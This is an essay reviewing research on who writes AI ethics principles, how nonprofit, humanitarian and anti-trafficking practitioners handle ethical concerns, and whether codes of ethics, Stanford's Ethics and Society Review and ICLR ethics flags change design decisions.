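Humanitarian workers have plenty of experience with AI tools, but few of their organisations have formally adopted them. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026) reports results from 1,729 practitioners in more than 120 countries. In January 2026, 95% had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had integrated it widely, and fewer than one in four had a formal AI policy. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* notes that use and formal policies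 had barely changed since 2025, when an earlier survey put them at 93% and 22%. The same article calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" because it appeals to exhausted teams with less money and more reports to write. Those teams are also the least likely to have time to comment on draft principles.

Some of this use happens without permission. The glossary of the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) defines "shadow AI" as tools that employees use without formal approval or oversight. An aid worker who has quietly put case notes into a chatbot has learned something useful about privacy rules, but has good reason not to tell a public consultation or even a manager.

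Invitations often go to managers. The European Commission's call favoured senior applicants, and an organisation asked for its official view will naturally send someone with authority to give it. A director can describe the mission, the budget and the main risks, but may not know, for example, that caseworkers override a risk score every Friday because the data arrives late. None of these surveys compares what managers and their staff would have told the same drafting group, so it is unknown how much information is lost by hearing from managers instead of staff.

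Researchers who study nonprofits also tend to hear more from senior staff and managers than from the people who implement AI projects. Of the 15 people Ali and colleagues interviewed, six were global heads, directors or senior advisers, five managed programmes or led technical work, and four worked on implementation as data scientists, innovation managers or AI specialists. Eleven of the 15 came from environmental organisations, so the interviews provide little evidence about humanitarian work.

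Some organisations can afford to send someone other than a manager. In 2024, leaders of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, which organises domestic workers in the United States, took about a dozen elected members of its worker council to Silicon Valley, where they met representatives of Anthropic and Google, as well as ethicists and lawmakers. The alliance is a national organisation with foundation support, but a local charity would struggle to pay for the flights.

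Low pay also limits whom organisations can send to help write AI ethics documents. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described struggling to attract qualified AI engineers, and organisations in the study could not match private-sector salaries. In a survey reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding*, 41% of respondents cited a lack of technical expertise in their own organisations. An organisation without an engineer may find it harder to turn a complaint about a system into a requirement that developers can test, though it can still say a great deal about fairness or consent.

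### What the research literature can pass on

Practitioners could still influence ethics documents indirectly, if researchers recorded their experience and the people who draft the documents read the research. That depends on how often nonprofits take part in the research. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (Rotter and Bailkoski, 2025) reviewed 65 studies, 31 of which developed a new AI tool for nonprofits. Nonprofits took no active part in 14 of these 31 studies, only supplied data or used the result in three, collaborated in ten, and led the work in four. Only about 9% of the 65 studies specifically concerned organisations with fewer than 15 employees.

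The newer literature on AI agents for social good contains even less field experience. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps, such as planning, looking things up and using other software. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on such agents, published between 2015 and 2026. Of these, 82 (73%) named no place where the system would operate, 16 claimed a global or very broad scope, and 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Only 28 (25%) reported any deployment or small test, and just five of those were deployments in the field.

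The labels are based only on titles and abstracts, so a paper that named a place only in its main text would count as naming none. Two language models labelled the papers first, and one of the researchers coded 50 of them by hand as a check. On the deployment label, each model agreed with the researcher on 70% of those papers, although the sample deliberately included difficult cases. The team also checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers named a place. The 73% figure for place is therefore a fairly reliable description of the abstracts, while the 25% figure for deployment is rougher.

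The field's youth alone doesn't explain the lack of deployment either. Of the papers from before 2023, 28% reported a deployment or test, compared with 25% of later ones. Papers that named a place were only slightly more likely to report one than those that didn't (29% against 25%).

Papers on institutions and social policy were the least likely to name a specific place or population, though place arguably matters most there. Nemkova and colleagues sorted papers by the UN development goals they addressed. None of the 47 papers in this group, which included work on justice, education and inequality, named a specific place or population, compared with six of 38 in health and welfare. A principle such as a right to appeal means little until someone specifies which office hears the appeal, in what language and how soon. Someone drafting an ethics document could read all 47 abstracts and find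 many proposed systems, but no named town or country in which to ask these questions.

Early simulations can test an agent's planning and may spare real people from a bad system, but they can't show what an overworked official does when the agent recommends cutting off a family's benefits. For evidence of that kind, the 112 papers offer five field deployments and whatever the 23 small tests recorded. The full papers surely contain more than their abstracts, and older kinds of AI for social good, such as the software for ranger patrols, have a longer field record. Even so, a committee that relies on published research about agents will learn much more about what people have proposed than about how it worked.

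### Whether practitioners want general principles

Practitioners may also stay away because they have more useful work to do. Doctors already have professional rules, and aid workers have humanitarian principles such as neutrality. Both might reasonably prefer two pages of rules for their own work to a seat on a committee that debates what fairness means for all of AI.

Rotter and Bailkoski credit cooperation among large organisations such as NetHope, a technology consortium of aid groups, with producing an AI ethics toolkit for nonprofits, a humanitarian code of conduct for AI and a guide to data governance. In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 62% of respondents said that clear guidelines or policies from their own organisation would significantly help them use AI more confidently and responsibly.

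Practitioners also make ethical decisions without waiting for a general document. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided AI for recruitment because of concerns about bias and privacy. Another rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source and refused to use AI in decisions when nobody could explain the output. Both justified these decisions about when to use AI by their organisations' values. The second interviewee's reasons match transparency, the most common principle in AI ethics documents. It is hard to tell whether the interviewee took that principle from an ethics document or whether people responsible for vulnerable clients arrive at it themselves.

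Lack of interest in the wider questions seems a weaker explanation. In the same survey, 74% of respondents called the misuse or loss of control of powerful AI a very urgent issue for civil society, and 41% said they took part in peer groups or coalitions. The two questions measure different things, and a person can worry about AI without wanting to write principles for it, but the answers suggest that many respondents see AI ethics as their concern.

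The preference for sector rules also doesn't explain why so few of those rules exist. If practitioners stayed away from general documents mainly because they had chosen to write their own, more than 38% of nonprofits should have written guidance by now. Many lack even the rules their staff say would help, which suggests a shortage of time, money and authority more than a deliberate rejection of general principles. A fairer test of whether frontline staff stay away by choice would be to pay them for those 21 days and count how many apply.

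## Why concerns from practice do not become ethical principles

Even a caseworker with a paid seat on a drafting group may leave out their most useful knowledge because nobody at work calls it ethics. If a risk score keeps missing families who have moved house, the caseworker reports a data problem. An ethicist might call it unfairness, but would have to hear about it first. Similarly, Rotter and Bailkoski note in their review of AI in nonprofits that humanitarian staff may not have time to verify an AI system's output in an emergency. A manager would probably treat this as a staffing problem, though it also undermines any principle that relies on human oversight. Rotter and Bailkoski themselves discuss ethics under the "technological context" of adoption.

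The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from efforts to combat human trafficking, a widely shared goal. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build, study or govern AI systems for this purpose, including investigators, academics, software engineers and people from survivor-support organisations. The study identifies each interviewee only by a letter.

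Trafficking is hard to observe, so these systems look for indirect signs of it. Some features of escort adverts that software treats as signs of trafficking also appear in adverts for consensual sex work, and supposed signs of labour trafficking appear in ordinary job adverts for migrants. In an invented set of 10,000 adverts, suppose 100 involve trafficking, and a sign appears in 80 of those and 990 of the rest. Software using that sign would flag 1,070 adverts, of which only about 7% involve trafficking. An engineer would call this low precision and look for a better sign, but the people behind the other 990 adverts could be visited by the police. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that choices about what counts as evidence are also ethical choices, whether or not the people making them notice.

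### From noticing a concern to building it in

The study traces concerns through four moments, which can overlap and repeat. People perceive something as a problem, judge how much it matters, act on it or fail to, and embed the result in a system's features, data or procedures.

One concern made it through all four. B, a computing researcher, helped develop a tool that screens workers for exploitation. Some workers had similar names, so the team considered collecting photographs to tell them apart. This began as a record-keeping question, but the team realized that a photograph could also put a worker in danger.

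Interviewee A, who had a background in law enforcement, looked for trafficking by linking visa, travel, address and financial records. When the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, A answered, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel take this as a sign that A's profession offered no ready way to discuss the concern. A may simply have been cautious, but A also treated biased data as "noise" to be cleaned up rather than as a wrong done to anyone.

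Failing to notice ethical concerns may be less common than failing at a later stage. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) reviews research in which software engineers identified a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. Their main difficulty was that they lacked the power to resolve them.

B's team weighed the value of photographs against the danger and decided that they carried "too much risk of harm". To protect workers, the developers overruled frontline practitioners who had supported collecting the photographs. E, who investigates the dark web, made the opposite kind of judgement, arguing that the seriousness of child trafficking justified gathering large amounts of personal data. H, who worked on a commercial platform for rating supply chains, said that revenue had to come first and that large public companies responded to investor pressure. Harm to workers therefore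 counted mainly when it was also a risk to the company.

B's team could act on its judgement partly because a research institute gave it time. D, an academic building a prototype to assess forced-labour risk at sea, concluded that responsible development required long contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it. D's fellowship provided no money, connections or mandate for this, and D lost motivation. Others passed the responsibility on. L, a software engineer, said ethics was up to whoever applied the technology, and E said the courts would decide in the end. But earlier choices of data and categories determine what reaches a court.

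At the last moment, a concern either becomes part of the system or is narrowed. B's tool collects no photographs, restricts access to voice recordings and asks workers whether they want help to leave their situation. E turned a commitment to responsible AI into spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. These checks are useful, but they narrowed the concern from whether anyone should collect the data to whether the results were reliable. K, a researcher who built tools for police and border agencies, objected that a system that prioritises only women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. K developed an alternative model, but few people adopted it.

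A successful decision can also be hard for outsiders to learn from. Anyone examining B's finished tool would find no photographs and no sign that people had argued about them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams record the alternatives they reject and their reasons. Without such a record, someone drafting principles would have to know whom to ask about those decisions.

The study relies on people's own accounts of their design work, not of drafting ethics documents, and the interviews include no example of a drafting group rejecting one of these concerns. Still, it is reasonable to infer that a concern will seldom reach an ethics consultation if the team that has it treats it as a quality control issue.

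### One cause, several meanings of privacy

The interviewees broadly agreed that exploitation was wrong and that their work should help stop it, but they disagreed on what privacy required.

| Interviewee | Work | What privacy required |
|---|---|---|
| N | Chatbot for people who may be exploited | Collecting almost nothing, since an abuser might be watching |
| G | Research on victim-assistance data | Keeping case records from the police and giving researchers artificial data instead |
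| F | Data tools for nonprofits | Giving small organisations the means to protect records that some were emailing as spreadsheets |
| K | Tools for police and border agencies | Accepting limits on identifying individuals, even at a cost to investigations |
| E | Online investigations | Securing the data already held, and otherwise using whatever exposed exploitation |

Do-Ngoc and Carmel explain such differences with two ideas from social science. An institutional logic is the set of purposes and routines that makes some actions seem natural in an organisation. A moral economy is the values and feelings by which a group judges good work. An investigator's worst failure is not finding a victim, while for someone who supports survivors it may be an abuser finding the victim first. N's team therefore worked to avoid leaving traces, many of which E would want. Their chatbot has no accounts, does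 not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly.

Stronger commitment would not settle this disagreement and might deepen it. The more E cares about finding exploited children, the more justified overriding privacy seems. Powell and colleagues describe a related problem in "technology for good" start-ups, where people sometimes credit an individual with virtue and overlook outcomes that don't match the good intentions.

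An interviewee's workplace did not fully determine their views either. K and E both worked on investigations, yet K called the limits on police capability "completely justified for human rights". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic training and work across several professions helped K see more concerns. That is plausible, but 14 interviews cannot separate the effect of training from that of temperament.

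### Explainability and exclusion

AI for social good practitioners also hold ethical knowledge that they treat as technical. For *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 practitioners in 2023 about explainable AI in Global South projects, such as detecting cassava disease and targeting humanitarian aid. Explainable AI is a set of methods that help people understand why a model produced a given output. Ethics documents usually place it under transparency.

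All 12 interviewees thought explainability would help their work, and six valued explanations as a way to check and correct their models. Only three used explainability methods, but Okolo and Lin counted anyone who could not name a method as a non-user. The other nine cited the effort of adding these methods, a lack of expertise or computing power, and projects that did not seem to need them. Okolo and Lin report that many of those who used the methods did so mainly to get papers published, though that group had only three people. Ten of the 12 worked at least partly in academia, so they probably felt more pressure to publish than nonprofit staff would.

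The interviewees knew more about explanation than their use of these methods suggests. One had tried LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, on translations of Ugandan languages. Neither could show whether a gendered translation of a gender-neutral sentence was right. Several thought users needed to understand the data more than the model's inner workings. One wrote simple operating instructions, and another said explanations help users dispute a model's output. A transparency principle based on these interviews might require a team to tell people what data it used and how to challenge a result, which is more specific than asking for an explainable model.

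Such a principle would still draw mostly on conversations with officials and other direct users. Several interviewees said it was important but difficult to involve indirect users, such as the citizens who do or do not receive aid. P12 met regularly with users but had no guide for doing so, and said, "I kinda just try my best."

Charity workers have ethical concerns, though the evidence is limited. Hansen (2025), in *Exclusion or Efficiency*, interviewed three people who worked with data or technology at three British charities. They saw the ethical risk of AI mainly as exclusion and its benefit mainly as efficiency. This was a pilot, and other charities may rank their concerns differently. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1 April 2026* (2026) found that data protection was charities' greatest concern about AI.

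Exclusion fits under fairness in existing ethics documents, and data protection fits under privacy, but the documents lack practical detail. A charity that keeps its telephone line open because some clients cannot use a chatbot has made a decision about fairness, but its staff may think of the decision as customer service.

Other concerns do not clearly fit an established principle. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw sustainability, neutrality and community trust as reasons to limit or reject AI. The eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified include sustainability and trust, but not neutrality, the humanitarian duty not to take sides in a conflict. An aid agency might protect its neutrality by turning down a software supplier that one side in a war also uses, but the record of that decision will probably stay in a procurement file.

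### Toolkits for individual developers

Many developers encounter AI ethics through toolkits, which are collections of software, worksheets or instructions for handling ethical problems. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill searched for toolkits in 2021 as a practitioner might, found 57 candidates and analysed 27. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code.

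Most of the toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual developers or data scientists. One stated that it would evaluate a model as fair if all its fairness metrics came out fair. Many urged teams to involve outsiders, including the people a system might harm, but gave little guidance on how to find them, what to ask or what to do if they objected. Outsiders were usually expected to supply information but had no power to change the design. Most toolkits assumed that a developer who noticed a problem could fix it or persuade the team to. Only one offered resources for workers to organise and gain the power to do this together.

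One exception, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gave community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors about automated systems. It assumed no programming skill, which suggests that the others were narrow by choice, not because the format required it.

Wong and colleagues warn that practitioners may stop seeing a problem as ethical if no toolkit covers it. They analysed the toolkits but did not study the people using them, so this remains a hypothesis. It fits the case of E, whose audits covered bias and data quality but not whether the data should be collected.

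Toolkits have spread since 2021. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025 and found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical issues. More companies used toolkits and guidelines, but these tools still often did not fit particular applications or daily work. The review left out studies that covered only public-sector developers or academic researchers, and about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, so it provides little evidence about social good projects elsewhere.

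### Whether there is a gap to close

Researchers use the term "principle-practice gap" for the difference between what AI ethics documents say and what development teams do. Some think the term misdescribes the problem, and the dispute affects who should write the documents.

Some researchers think the principles are sound but have not been applied successfully. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for the gap between principles and practice, including a divide between disciplines and an excess of tools. It proposes a structured assessment of a system's impact, illustrated with a forest restoration project. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) argues that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice". It attributes this to abstract wording, conflicts between values, the difficulty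 of measuring success, the division of work among many teams, and a lack of advocates and accountability inside organisations.

If this side is right, ethicists and policy experts can write the principles, and practitioners are needed mainly to translate and test them. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) tried to translate principles into an online guide organized by stage of software development. They sent a survey about the guide to 40 self-driving vehicle companies and received nine responses. Respondents found it relatable but wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples. Nine responses are weak evidence, but these requests are what we would expect if some of the content had to come from practitioners.

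Others argue that principles get their meaning in practice, so there is no finished principle to apply. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object that a "gap" between principles and practice implies that the two are separate and fixed, with a one-way route between them. In fieldwork with three start-ups, they found that principles and practices were intertwined and kept changing.

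In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes how a Finnish start-up narrowed its principles while creating public registers of the AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with several principles and chose transparency because it could act on it. It then decided that transparency would mean a website where developers disclosed risks and other facts about their systems. By the end, transparency meant little more than self-reporting. Nobody had to plan this, because the start-up needed developers and city governments to cooperate, and they influenced what it could ask of them. On this view, people who make design decisions are already deciding what principles mean, so they should help write ethics documents and keep revising them.

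The trafficking interviews best support the first side where people knew what they wanted to do but could not do it. D needed money and contacts, which a better understanding of participation would not have supplied. C, who analysed companies' statements on modern slavery, wished the project had found better ways to involve survivors. Okolo and Lin's interviews give weaker support. Everyone they interviewed valued explainability and few used it, but some meant software that ranks a model's inputs and others meant plain instructions, so they were not all failing to apply the same principle.

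The second side has the stronger case on perception and judgement. A privacy principle could have warned B's team about photographs, but the duty to get the right help to the right worker was a reason to use them. N and E could both sign a document that promised to respect privacy. F complained that people in the field "just speak words like accountability" without saying what they mean. O, who ran digital reporting platforms for workers, feared that applying Western ideas of human rights in Asia could become a form of colonialism, and wanted people from several regions to define shared terms together.

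However, if practice alone gives privacy its meaning, E's version is as good as N's. Anyone who objects to E's view that exploitation cancels the right to privacy needs a standard from outside E's profession. Moats offers a partial answer. He accepts that some narrowing is inevitable and asks whether people can reverse it and whether complaints from outsiders can influence it. E's audits do poorly on this test because they check whether results are reliable and give people no way to object to the data collection itself.

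*A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* (Herzog and Blank, 2024) takes a middle position, keeping the principles but proposing that people with special knowledge of a subject help work out what those principles require. The trafficking interviews suggest that the choice of people would matter a great deal. A and E would probably write a privacy principle that allowed investigators to link records, while N and G would probably write one that restricted linking. Even a group of all four would include no survivors, since Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any, and few of their interviewees described working with survivors directly. F asked how anyone could know whether a tool was effective without taking survivors' views into account.

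## Whether codes and ethics reviews change design decisions

A privacy principle protects survivors only if someone builds a system differently because of it, no matter who wrote it. Projects that involve practitioners or communities should also be judged by whether they change designs, and judging them fairly requires knowing how often an ordinary code or ethics review does so. In two experiments, reading a code made no detectable difference to what people said they would do. Reviews that could hold up funding or publication did better, but only a minority of the people and papers that researchers followed up showed a definite change.

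### Two experiments with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The code covers computing in general, but like many AI ethics documents, it sets out broad principles without legal force. The ACM describes it as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making".

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Pilot interviews suggested that people would struggle to recall their own ethical decisions at work, or would rather not discuss them. The team therefore took most of its dilemmas from questions developers had posted on the forum Stack Exchange, and the rest from an older experiment on business students. It tested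 21 dilemmas on nine graduate students and kept 11, mostly ones the students disagreed on, because a code can't improve an answer that everyone already gets right.

Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 people to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and gave them a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, everyone then chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

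The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. For five of the dilemmas, the table gives the share of each group that chose the first of the two actions.

| Dilemma | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software that evades a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
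| Taking company data home | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Responsibility to report | 79% | 68% | 71% | 59% |
| Collecting user data | 28% | 44% | 31% | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

The test-evading software resembles Volkswagen's in the "Dieselgate" scandal, which cut cars' emissions only when it detected an inspection. About two in five professionals said they would write it, and those who had the code of ethics were slightly more willing. Hardly anyone would take company data home, so the code could have done little to lower that number. The largest gap was on intellectual property, where 71% of professionals with the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of those without it. But students showed no such gap, and one large difference among 22 comparisons is unsurprising. If the comparisons were independent and the code had no effect, the chance of at least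 one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about two in three, so the researchers corrected for repeated testing.

Participants may have skipped the code. McNamara and colleagues tracked how students used the web page containing it, and excluding two who had barely looked at it did not change the result. They did not track professionals, for privacy reasons.

Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, ran a similar randomised trial with 225 students and professionals. They presented the 2018 code in a multimedia format and asked participants about dilemmas and their own morality. Again, they found no significant difference between those who saw the code and those who did not. They describe this exposure as passive and suggest that future trials test more active forms.

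### What the null results can show

A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers calculate in advance how large an effect their sample could detect, because a trial that is too small gives noisy results and can waste partner organisations' time. For a question with two answers and evenly divided opinion, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people in each group. With two equal groups, that is about 27 percentage points for McNamara and colleagues' 105 professionals and about 19 points for 225 people. Correcting for testing several dilemmas raises both figures.

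In the dilemma about reporting, for example, 71% of professionals chose the first action with the code and 59% without it, a gap of about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 31 points. A code that changed one answer in eight would be well worth having, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. However, the two trials do make a large effect across many decisions unlikely.

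The control group in McNamara and colleagues' study read that the company held strong ethical standards, which served as a general reminder about ethics. The study therefore tested what the text of the code adds to such a reminder, not whether the reminder itself had an effect.

Surveys of this kind cannot detect some of the ways a code might work. A dilemma presents an ethical problem that somebody has already noticed. Interviewee A, who treated biased trafficking data as "noise", had trouble noticing the problem, and a code that helped A see a possible wrong could be useful without changing any answers on a questionnaire. A code may also give an employee grounds for refusing a manager's instruction, but survey participants are not answering to a manager. Participants also had only two actions to choose from, so they could not propose a better design, as B's team did when it dropped the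 photographs.

One of these limits, though, suggests that codes could have even less effect at work than in the survey. Participants only reported what they would do, and a principled answer is easier to give in a survey than with a deadline and an annoyed client. Experiments in other professions don't settle whether codes work. Several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others found no effect.

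A side result from the first experiment may be more useful to people who write ethics documents. Of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate when asked whether they recognised any news stories, none said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew about Dieselgate, so students who follow such news may already have been more cautious. A researcher could easily test whether a real case influences decisions more than principles do, by giving half the participants a page of principles and the other half a page about a welfare system that wrongly cut off families' benefits. Practitioners would be well placed to write the second page.

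### Workshops in which designs changed

Christina Cociancig, Hendrik Heuer and Andreas Breiter got a more encouraging result from workshops in which AI developers in Germany made prototypes of AI tools for hypothetical uses. *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025), a notice from CAIS, the German research institute where Heuer works, gives their main finding as "a strong influence of ethics on design decisions". The developers added technical measures to their designs to benefit users and other people affected.

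The workshops used value sensitive design, in which designers consider from the start whom a system will affect and what matters to those people. The researchers then used established AI ethics guidelines to classify the principles involved. They recommended that teams involve people in design and avoid full automation where a system affects humans. They also wanted developers to have the power to build in privacy measures from the beginning.

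Cociancig's doctoral dissertation, *AI ethics unwrapped* (2025), describes the results of workshops and interviews more cautiously. Developers did engage with ethical values, but how they did so depended on the context, their own motivations and what they saw as users' best interests. They seem to have been using their judgement more than applying a guideline.

At least three things could explain why the designs changed. The developers may have known and followed ethical guidelines. The workshop format may have led them to think about people they would otherwise have forgotten. Or the setting may have made ethical choices easy, because a hypothetical tool has no launch date and no customer who has already paid for a version without privacy measures. The first explanation is the least convincing, because the guidelines are documented only as something the researchers used in their analysis,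 and sorting a decision under "privacy" does not show that a privacy principle caused it.

The contrast with the ACM experiments suggests that time and freedom to design matter more than a written guideline, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish this. A direct test would run the same workshop with and without a guideline, and with and without a facilitator who asks about affected people. If designs improved equally in both facilitated versions, the guideline would have added little. The developers would then need to take their designs back to work, so that researchers could check a few months later which privacy measures remained.

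### A review that holds up the money

Universities and funders can require ethical reflection before they approve or fund a project. In the United States, institutional review boards examine research for risks to participants, but under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results. A team that trains a model on existing data may therefore need no ethics approval, even if the model could later harm thousands of people.

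Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover these wider risks. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped create it, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "we have one point of leverage", meaning the moment when researchers apply for internal funding. Unlike checklists and other voluntary tools, the review applies to everyone the institute wants to fund.

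Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant application, usually of about a page. It describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also gives principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design follows them.
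2. The funding programme judges the applications on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, though researchers never see the score.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks other teams to respond.
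5. The panel's chairs and the researchers exchange messages, or meet, until they have a reasonable plan for the risks.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding programme, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, the exchange between panel and researchers takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding but treats this as a last resort.

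In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, though the threat of refusal may have made researchers take the process seriously.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. In the survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Judging by the published chart, this was 15 of 26 responses, including five that agreed only "somewhat". Stanford's 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, four out of six (67%) reported an influence. One different answer would have made that 50% or 83%, so it provides almost no evidence that a longer exchange had more influence.

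"Influenced the design" can also mean many things, and the interviews were more specific. Researchers from outside the review and the funding programme spoke to 16 grantees. Four could name a concrete part of their research that had changed:

- One team, which worked on well-being in buildings, made privacy its leading research question.
- One reported another significant change.
- One changed how the project worked with local experts.
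- One changed its approach to privacy and possible misuse.

Six more were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to affect it. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments could have made a difference, but they concerned data collection that the team had already finished.

Four of 16 researchers (25%) reported a definite change, and the only evidence is their own accounts. The head of the buildings project said the team "might flip our whole research approach", which is a little less definite than adopting a new research question. Bernstein and colleagues cannot tell what these teams would have done without the review, because they had no control group and did not measure researchers' habits beforehand. Some applicants had also chosen this grant because it came with an ethics review.

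The survey and interviews may also understate the effect of the review, because researchers had to think about risks before the panel saw anything. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology so that the panel would not embarrass them. A team that dropped a risky feature at that stage might have passed the review without comment and later forgotten that the review had prompted the change.

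In one project, a large team wanted to build AI tutors. The ethics review panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might serve those most likely to drop out poorly. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups of students. If they kept the commitment about teachers, the review changed a design decision, or at least made it firmer.

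A second team wanted to detect stress at work without attaching sensors to anyone. An oppressive employer could use such a system for surveillance. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data and promised that every paper about the system would describe its privacy features and why they mattered. That promise may influence other developers, but it only covers what the team publishes, and an employer who bought a commercial version could still leave those features out.

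The panel raised new risks in 26 of the 35 seed proposals but offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six, and suggested a possible collaborator in two. Some researchers wanted more help. One medical researcher said the hard part was judging how much a particular concern mattered, and that the review had not helped to weigh the benefits against the harms. The charity choosing between two thresholds would have the same complaint about a panel that asked only whether its choice was fair.

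All the panellists were academics, from departments such as anthropology, medicine and computer science. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation. The panel could still ask a team to involve them, and how to include affected groups was one of its most frequent concerns. An ethics review might therefore lead to participation even when no one from the affected groups sits on the panel.

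The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the exclusion of affected communities in 26%. The letter includes no newer figure for how many projects changed, but it does describe individual cases. In one, researchers building a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel encouraged stronger measures. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the review for help. The review's staff had the time and mandate to fill the gap, and they developed a framework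 on misuse in biomedicine.

Much larger funders have used similar procedures. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's former research programme reviewed every proposal in line for funding. Applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, and at least two outside experts screened proposals that needed a closer look. This suggests that a funder of AI for social good could afford a review, but it doesn't show that the reviews changed any projects.

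### What happened to papers after an ethics flag

Academic conferences can refuse to publish a paper, but usually after the research is complete. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what authors did after a flagged paper was not accepted. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers.

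The team collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with a flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting, so the team searched a publication database for likely matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they compared the part of the research that the reviewer had criticised with the same part of the new version.

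| What changed in relation to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors had not changed the criticised methods and procedures. In the other 17%, they had made changes such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests or restricting who could obtain the data. These changes are design decisions. The researchers checked for them in the papers instead of relying on the authors' memories, which makes their evidence on whether a change took place firmer than that from Stanford's survey.

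The evidence is equally weak on why projects changed. Nishi and colleagues point out that authors may change a method because the project has moved on. The study also did not compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so some of the 76 changed projects might have changed anyway. An unchanged paper is not necessarily a failure, because the flag may have been mistaken. In most of the 25 review histories that the team read in full, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical issue.

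The study could also have missed flags that led to changes. It left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers. It also found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 papers. Some of those authors may have abandoned a project because of the criticism, a decision that rarely leaves a second paper to compare. If 100 had abandoned a project for that reason, the share of flags followed by a real change would rise from 17% to 32%.

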